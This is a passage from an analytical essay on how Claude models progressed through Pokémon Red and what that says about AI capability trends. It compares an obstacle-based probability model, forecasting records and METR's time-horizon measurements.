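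The argument about timing is weak, because a company can change its mind, and each month without a win made the stream more embarrassing. The gradual improvement is better evidence. Opus 4.7 still spent nearly a day stuck on a single boulder, which shouldn't happen to a model that had practised the game thousands of times.

Hu leaves open whether Fable 5 had special training on FireRed. The internet contains so much about the game that ordinary training could explain everything in the logs, and Hu has no evidence of special training. Fable 5's long search for a way out of Viridian Forest counts against it, since the forest is one of the first places such training would cover.

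Hu proposes testing models on a version of the game with a changed map, where Viridian City is no longer to the north and remembered directions are wrong. That would show how much a model depends on memory, but not where the memory came from, because a model that had read guides and one that had practised the game would both get lost. The late boulder puzzles in the original game could help tell them apart. No Claude model has learned to solve these reliably from guides, so a model that pushed every boulder straight to its switch on the first attempt would probably have practised. Anthropic has a complete FireRed run by Fable 5 that would show how it handled the puzzles, but has published only the time-lapse video.

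## What the Claude runs show about the pace of improvement

Measured by badges, Claude's progress appears to stall and then jump. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three badges in early 2025, and none of the next four Claude models on the stream won more than three. Opus 4.5 then won all eight by late January 2026, and Opus 4.7 finished the game in May.

The same record looks smoother when measured in steps. After reaching the last town before Mt. Moon, 3.7 Sonnet took about 16,000 steps to get through the cave, while Opus 4.5 took about 1,000. The three models after Opus 4 reached Celadon City progressively faster, although they all got stuck there.

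### The case for steady growth

People who followed the runs mostly think Claude improved gradually. The viewer who wrote up the win thought Opus 4.7 was smarter than Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but not by a big leap, and won because many smaller improvements had added up. Another writer found no clear moment when Claude went from stumbling around Mt. Moon to playing with ease. Its memory, spatial reasoning and ability to drop a bad idea all improved until they were just good enough.

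Viewers reported that 3.7 Sonnet rarely seemed to recall anything older than its last few messages, even when the information was still in its context. It read its notes so unpredictably that people in the stream's chat used to guess whether it would read them. They said Opus 4.5 could usually keep track of about the past 15 minutes, and Opus 4.6 played much like it, with a few improvements that saved an enormous number of steps.

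Newer models were worse in some ways. Opus 4.5 was the only Claude model that treated items on the ground as worthless, and Opus 4.7 seemed a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6. Hindsight can also make progress look smoother than it was. This is less of a concern for Opus 4.5, because viewers had described most of its improvements by December 2025, when nobody knew how or when Claude would finish.

### Why finishing can look sudden

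A small model shows how gradual improvement can produce a sudden win. Suppose a game is a series of obstacles, and the player has to pass each one before reaching the next. Each attempt at an obstacle takes a certain number of steps and has a certain chance of success. With a chance of one in five, the player needs five attempts on average. The expected length of the game is therefore:

*expected steps = sum over all obstacles of (steps per attempt ÷ chance of passing)*

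Suppose an agent faces three obstacles, each attempt takes 1,000 steps, and its chances of success per attempt are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.001. On average, it will need 1,250, 2,000 and 1,000,000 steps to pass them, or 1,003,250 in total. A better agent that always passed the first two on its first try would save only 1,250 steps, which viewers would hardly notice.

If the chance of passing the last obstacle rises to 0.2, the total falls to 8,250 steps. Opus 4.5 took its first 48,854 steps in a little over 300 hours, or about 22 seconds per step. At that pace, the first agent would need more than eight months to finish, and the agent with the 0.2 chance would need about two days.

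The four agents in the table differ only at the last obstacle, where each agent is ten times as likely to succeed as the previous one. A hundred attempts would take almost four weeks at Opus 4.5's pace.

| Chance of passing the last obstacle | Expected steps for the whole game | Chance of passing it within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,003,250 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,003,250 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 103,250 | 63% |
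| 0.1 | 13,250 | Over 99.9% |

The improvement from one agent to the next is perfectly regular. But if each agent had a hundred attempts, the first two would probably fail every time, and the last would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Even the change from 0.001 to 0.2 doesn't require a leap in any one ability. Suppose an agent must get three things right to pass an obstacle, and has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If each chance rises to 60%, its chance of passing rises to about 0.22.

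A sudden win could come from steady improvement or from a leap in a single ability, and we need to know more about the obstacle to tell which.

### The model and Victory Road

To solve a boulder puzzle in Victory Road, Claude has to notice the switch, realise that the boulder belongs there and get the boulder onto it. If Claude almost never manages one of these steps, it will almost never solve the puzzle. Viewers disagree about whether Opus 4.6 failed because of its vision or its reasoning, which is a disagreement about which step it was least likely to manage.

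Opus 4.7 saw the switches, a real and fairly abrupt improvement. But it still took nearly a day to push one boulder far enough to the left, so its chance of success on any one attempt was probably well below 100%. The simplest explanation is that vision improved a lot, the other abilities were already adequate, and the product of these abilities became large enough to finish the game.

The model also helps explain the drop from about 230,000 steps with Opus 4.5 to about 30,000 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 spent roughly 179,000 of its steps, or 78%, in four places: the Silph Co. tower, the Cinnabar mansion, the path around Erika's gym and one spot in Team Rocket's hideout. Everything else took it about 51,000 steps, including some in Victory Road. Opus 4.6 covered the whole route up to Victory Road in 30,000, so it was probably somewhat faster in general, but most of the nearly eightfold drop came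 from the four places where Opus 4.5 had done badly.

The formula depends on assumptions that Claude's runs don't fully meet. One is that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance of success next time. Good notes raise that chance after each failure. If a boulder could go in 50 places and Claude picks one at random each time, it needs 50 tries on average. If it writes down the places it has tried and skips them, it needs about 25. But a false note can keep Claude from trying the right answer for weeks.

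The formula also assumes that Claude never loses progress. Suppose Victory Road had three puzzles, each with a 50% chance of success per attempt. If solved puzzles stay solved, Claude needs six attempts on average. If every failure sends it back to the first puzzle, it needs 14. Using Dig in Victory Road set Claude back in a similar way, so Opus 4.7, which didn't have the move, fit this assumption better than earlier Claude models did.

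### The progress charts

The account of the winning run includes charts of Claude's progress, one of them credited to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. A reader wondered how the chart of step counts could show progress always moving forward, since Claude can reach many of the milestones in different orders.

Opus 4.5, for example, got through Team Rocket's hideout before it beat Erika. If a chart lists Erika's gym first, a line through the raw data goes backwards in time. A chart can easily avoid this by counting the milestones reached in any order, or by crediting a milestone only after Claude has reached all the ones listed before it. The second method would show Opus 4.5 completing the hideout thousands of steps late, at the same moment as Erika's gym. That would look like a sudden advance, although Claude had finished the hideout long before.

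This matters most for Opus 4.7, because it left many dungeons halfway through and finished them later. When the reader plotted the raw data, using the first time Claude entered each dungeon, there were many more cases of Claude going in, doing something else and coming out later. Showing the total steps Claude spent in each dungeon would be clearer, and would also show which obstacles each new model handled better, which a single line hides.

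The changes to the harness are a bigger problem, because a trend line through all the models combines results from different conditions. Hershey made Team Rocket's hideout easier for Opus 4.5, then gave Opus 4.7 new tools and let it send more button presses per step.

One viewer suspects that Opus 4.7 would look slower than Opus 4.6 if the chart counted button presses. That's possible, but no one has published a count. The same viewer points out that earlier models might mostly have made more mistakes with longer sequences of presses, so giving them the new limit wouldn't necessarily have made them faster.

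Statisticians deal with this kind of break by measuring the same thing under both the old and the new conditions. Here, that would mean rerunning Opus 4.6 in the Opus 4.7 harness. At 22 seconds per step, getting to Victory Road would take about eight days and cost very roughly $550. Several people asked for such a comparison after the win. The reply was that Pokémon is too long and expensive to be a rigorous benchmark. That is true of a full set of repeated playthroughs, but it is a less convincing objection to one rerun.

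### What one run per model can tell us

Even with an identical harness, a single run is weak evidence of how long a model usually takes to pass a hard obstacle. When each attempt has a small chance of success, the number of attempts needed varies widely. About one run in 20 takes less than 5% of the average time, and another one in 20 takes more than three times the average.

Opus 4.5 needed 112,000 steps to get out of the Cinnabar mansion. If we treat those steps as a series of independent attempts, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 37,000 to 2.2 million steps (a 90% interval), so this run may have been much slower or much faster than average.

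Comparing two models is just as hard. If two equally good models each face one such obstacle once, there is a 22% chance that one takes at least eight times as long as the other. Luck evens out somewhat with more obstacles, so if two equally hard dungeons took up almost the whole run, that chance would fall to about 7%. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore probably real, but its measured size could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

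The order of the results is better evidence than any single gap. Eight Claude models have had long runs on the public stream, from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7, and only the three newest got past Celadon City. If luck alone had decided which three got through, the chance of it being exactly the newest three would be 1 in 56, so Claude's progress is unlikely to be just luck. The harness may still have helped, since it began labeling arrow tiles before the first success.

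Hershey's practice of starting over when Anthropic releases a new model also affects the record, because some models get more time than others. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both count as stuck in Victory Road, but Opus 4.5 had only about two weeks there before Opus 4.6 replaced it, while Opus 4.6 had months. In the table above, an agent with a 1% chance of passing the last obstacle on each attempt has a 63% chance of passing it within 100 attempts but only an 18% chance within 20. One viewer wrote in January 2026 that Opus 4.5 would probably finish if it had unlimited time, but this can no longer be checked because its run has ended.

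Researchers can measure the chance of success directly in games that take hours instead of weeks. Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark uses the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models, which could barely win only months earlier, now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Someone who watched one game at each setting might have seen a win and a loss, and wrongly concluded that the models always win at the easiest setting and can't win at the hardest.

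Repeated games also give a much narrower range of plausible win rates. If a model wins 18 games out of 20, its true win rate is very likely between 68% and 99%, while a single win is compatible with almost any win rate.

### When people expected Claude to win

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and are scored for accuracy, opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) on March 11, 2025, shortly after the stream began. An early version of the page shows a median forecast of July 13, 2025, with a 50% chance that Claude would finish between June 12 and September 4 and a 4.9% chance that it would finish after the end of the year.

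Claude finished about 14 months after the question opened, compared with a median forecast of four months. That forecast came from only five people. In a later Metaculus snapshot, with eight forecasters, the estimate had moved past December 31, 2025, the latest date the question allowed.

One forecaster who followed the stream accepts part of the blame for the early forecasts, because they regularly gave the others updates and impressions. If most of the group relied on this one enthusiastic viewer, the median reflected even less independent judgement than five forecasts normally would.

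The same viewer was much happier with a new Metaculus question for 2026. From February onwards, the forecasts mostly pointed to May or June, and Claude beat the game in May. This question was far easier because Opus 4.5 had already earned all eight badges, so forecasters knew which cave was left and why Claude was stuck there. Anthropic was also releasing a new Opus model every few months, and the next one needed to solve only a few more puzzles.

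Expectations for individual milestones changed quickly. In July 2025, bettors on Manifold gave Claude a 73% chance of winning a fourth badge in its current run and a 71% chance of entering Erika's gym. By early August, those chances had fallen to 37% and 24%. Some of the drop probably reflects growing doubt about Opus 4. But any milestone still unmet when Hershey reset the game would count as a failure, so bettors may also have been expecting a new model.

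Whether a forecast proved right depended heavily on the definition of a win. Another Manifold question, *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, allowed any language model to qualify. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but the question's creator didn't count that run because its developer had added the boulder-puzzle helper partway through. The question resolved to yes in June 2025, almost a year before Claude's win.

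Hershey was more cautious than the early Metaculus forecasters. In early 2025, he told The Information that he suspected 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't finish, and that even if it got out of Mt. Moon, it would struggle in the Safari Zone. 3.7 Sonnet didn't finish, but he was probably wrong about the obstacle. It never reached the Safari Zone, and Opus 4.5 needed less than a sixth as many steps there as in the Silph Co. tower.

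### Most other forecasts were too slow

Forecasts of AI progress in general, by contrast, have tended to be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results up to October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

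Some of Todd's own forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. He also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had already scored 53% a year before that.

The largest forecasting error was about famous open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar award, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

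He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged low scores. On the kind of curve that progress was following, going from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects about two more will guess too low.

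Todd's finding doesn't hold for every set of forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and AI scored 72.6%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

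Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, overestimated AI progress on almost every benchmark in her forecasts for 2025. But she underestimated the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, forecasting about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. The forecasts in Todd's review also aren't independent, because scores in mathematics, scores in programming and revenue all rose partly for the same reason. They show that many people misjudged one period of fast progress, but not that people always underestimate AI.

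### Extrapolating from a demonstration

The early Pokémon forecasters made a different mistake from the mathematics forecasters. In March 2025, they had just seen Claude go from failing to leave the first town to winning three badges, and they expected that pace to continue. But those badges gave them little information about how Claude would do in a tower or a mansion it had never entered. In the obstacle model, an agent can be excellent at every obstacle it has faced and still have a 0.0001 chance of getting past the next one.

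In the table above, the agent with a 0.0001 chance of success is only three improvements away from almost certain success, but someone who tested the first two would have seen little sign that success was close. The researchers who expected AI to need until 2054 could see a hard obstacle, and they seem to have assumed that a tiny chance of success meant success was far off.

This also explains why a benchmark can be easier to extrapolate than a playthrough. A benchmark of several hundred problems usually contains easy, medium and hard ones, and each better model solves a few more, so the average score rises fairly smoothly. A playthrough isn't finished until the agent passes the hardest obstacle. To predict when that will happen, forecasters need to know what the obstacle is and how quickly new models are getting better at it. The Metaculus forecasters knew the obstacle in February 2026 but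 not in March 2025.

In January 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude had on the stream. By August, Planned Obsolescence counted this as achieved, citing wins by Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. Opus 4.7's win alone wouldn't really meet that standard, because it took months of play. Fable 5 comes much closer if its run really took 50 hours.

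Across all her categories, Cotra found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She doesn't think this should automatically raise her estimates for much larger events, such as AI taking over its own research and development. One reason is that she chose her milestones partly for being easy to specify, which also makes tasks easier for AI. Pokémon is such a task, because the game shows when a gym is beaten and when the story is over. Her list also included organising a wedding for 100 guests, which in August she considered AI nowhere near achieving.

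## How Pokémon compares with other measures of agent progress

Pokémon Red takes people about 26 hours to finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress, which also measures models in hours of human work. The latest version puts leading models at about one working week. An hour of Pokémon is very different from an hour on METR's chart, so a model finishing the game doesn't show that it can do 26 hours of other work.

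### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. One example, described by Understanding AI, takes programmers about eight hours. The agent must speed up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking any of the tool's functions.

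For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half), and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of tasks that take people two and a half hours, and on 20% of tasks that take them 40 hours.

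GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The latest estimates

By 2026, the tasks were too easy, and in May METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore updated the measurements in November with tasks that would take people far longer.

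*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the new tasks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year. With the tasks METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time was about 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 197 days over the whole record.

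The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The newest figures may be even less certain, because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

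Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found almost no relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI when the human time is between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

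### Does finishing a 26-hour game mean a 26-hour horizon?

The table compares METR's estimates with the same models' results in Pokémon Red.

| Model | Software time horizon | Furthest point in Pokémon Red |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | Three badges |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Finished the game |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |
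| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |

GPT-5 finished the game with a horizon less than a tenth of the game's length. Opus 4.6 had a horizon about five times as long as GPT-5's and didn't finish. The two played with different harnesses, which may explain the difference. But GPT-5's result alone shows that an agent doesn't need a 26-hour horizon to finish a 26-hour game.

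One reason is that most of those 26 hours are routine. The player walks down roads, reads conversations and wins easy battles. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them separately. Pokémon isn't quite like that, since the player has to win the badges with one team in one world. But the game keeps track of the team, the items and the open gates, so an agent can often start the next stretch without remembering much about the last one.

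METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The Cinnabar mansion, with its switches and changing barriers, comes close to this kind of task.

The player can also undo most mistakes and retry as often as they like. Suppose the game consists of 52 half-hour stretches, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each one. If a single failure ended the run, the agent would finish only 0.4% of the time. With unlimited attempts at each stretch, it always finishes eventually, after about 58 attempts in total on average. Yet an agent that succeeds on 90% of half-hour tasks has a horizon of only four and a half hours if *b* is 1 in the formula above.

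An agent can also fix mistakes during a METR task, but its tokens and time are limited, and only the final result counts. The Pokémon streams have no such limits, and some runs took hundreds of hours.

Even with a strict limit, one completed game would show very little about a horizon, because it is a single result on a single task. The simplified formula, with *b* again equal to 1, gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 8% on software tasks that take people 26 hours, so a single success at that length is quite possible for a model with a much shorter horizon.

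The 26 hours aren't comparable to METR's human times either. They come from people playing for fun, while METR's testers are experts trying to be fast. In Pokémon Emerald, the top speedrunner finished the opening 4.6 times as fast as the average player. At that ratio, an expert would finish Red in under six hours. But METR's testers are new to the task, unlike a speedrunner who has memorised the route, so the comparable time is probably between that figure and 26 hours.

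### Does getting stuck mean an agent is weak?

A model that can't finish a children's game can still do much else, as the software results show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon in one run, but it could complete about half of METR's 50-minute programming tasks. Opus 4.5 spent four days walking around Erika's gym because it didn't notice a tree. According to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, the same model had a 50% success rate on tasks of about five hours.

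The contrast with Pokémon is even sharper in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence reports that in July 2026, two months after Claude first finished Pokémon Red, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the same period, AI agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Someone who judged AI only by its progress through Victory Road that spring would not have expected these results.

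The game can also exaggerate the difference between two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 to speed up a script for training a model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. That 1.8-fold improvement is large, but the gap looks larger in Pokémon, where Opus 4.6 never finished Red and Fable 5 finished FireRed with less help from the harness.

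Still, getting stuck reveals real weaknesses. Opus 4.5 relied on false notes for weeks, and the same mistake could cause trouble in any long project. But a model with such a weakness can be excellent at work that rarely exposes it.

### Why software came first

A programming task reaches the model as text, which language models handle best. The files also stay in place, so the model can search them again when it forgets something. In Pokémon, especially in a vision-only harness, the model has to recognise a tree or a switch from a few coarse pixels, combine hundreds of pictures into a map, and remember a building it passed a thousand steps ago.

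Mistakes are also easier to detect in software than in Pokémon. A failed test often points to the faulty line within seconds. When Claude leaves a floor of the Silph Co. tower without the Card Key, no error message appears, and Claude may not realise for weeks that it missed the item.

The third difference is training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. The estimates from November 2026 show no slowdown so far.

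Pokémon would suit this training reasonably well, because the game records every badge. Pleines and colleagues trained their small network with rewards based on such records. So automatic checking alone can't explain why software came first. AI companies have much more to gain from a model that programs well than from one that plays Pokémon well, so they presumably spent far more effort on programming.

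Newer models have improved at visual tasks too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, in simulations where it took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Poor vision is therefore a better explanation for the Pokémon failures of 2025 than for what the newest models still can't do.

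### Which is the better guide to open-ended work?

Hershey told The Information in February 2025 that Pokémon was "a much more visceral way of seeing general improvement on intelligence". When the reporter asked whether finishing the game would mean artificial general intelligence had arrived, Hershey's colleague Dianne Na Penn laughed and replied, "We'd be a lot closer". Hershey said it would make him question some things.

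Hershey is right that the stream makes improvement visible. Anyone can see the difference between a model that can't leave a house and one that wins eight badges, while few can judge a faster trading tool. But viewers can't easily tell whether the improvement is general, because a model might get further by reasoning better, seeing better or having a better harness.

Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, values games because they show how well an agent can try things, learn from the results and improve over several hours, provided the harness isn't specific to the game. She thinks the fairest way to compare agents with people is by how much computation each needs to reach the same level. She estimates that a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and a leading model about 4 × 10^11 per token.

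Hu's FireRed run allows a rough version of this comparison. A child who takes 30 hours to finish FireRed would use about 10^20 operations. Fable 5 processed or wrote about 1,300 new tokens per step in Hu's run. If the whole game took 20,000 steps, that would be 26 million tokens and about 10^19 operations, a tenth of the child's total. This supports Cotra's view that Claude learns the game more efficiently, but estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. The calculation also leaves out Claude's training, during which it read about Pokémon, and everything the child learned before starting the game.

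Other researchers doubt that any test with a clear right answer is a good guide to open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with better models and harnesses.

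METR's new tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Newsroom America, Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few such tasks, so nobody can yet say how fast this ability is growing.

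The gap also appears in office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI, he calculates horizons at an 80% success rate of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The figures extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

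Those ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the longer horizons from other benchmark scores, and some tasks that employees give a model may be impossible. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain ratios this large, and OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

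Pokémon falls on the verifiable side of the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe. The goal never changes, the game shows when the player has won, and success doesn't depend on a client's approval. In those respects, it is no closer to open-ended work than METR's tasks are. It does add information about how an agent copes with its own mistakes and fading memory over weeks. METR's measure is clearly better for predicting how well a model will program. Neither measure is much use for predicting whether a model can run a research project or plan a wedding, unless it is combined with tests of judgment.

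### Is Claude improving twice as fast?

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

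The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

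METR guesses that AI's own help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Pokémon is a well-specified task, and Claude's record covers both periods. Claude 3.0 Sonnet, from March 2024, never left the first house, and by October 2025 no Claude model had won more than three badges. In the next seven months, Claude won the other five and finished the game, earning badges about 4.5 times as fast as in the first period. If the second period runs to October 2026, as METR's does, the factor falls to 2.6 because there were no badges left to win.

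Neither figure means much, because badges aren't equally hard, steady improvement can end in a sudden win, and Hershey changed the harness after October 2025. The record is therefore consistent with a doubling, but also with no acceleration. A lack of any progress after October 2025 would have counted slightly against METR's estimate.

The public stream also leaves out Anthropic's internal models, which matter most to the argument. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading.
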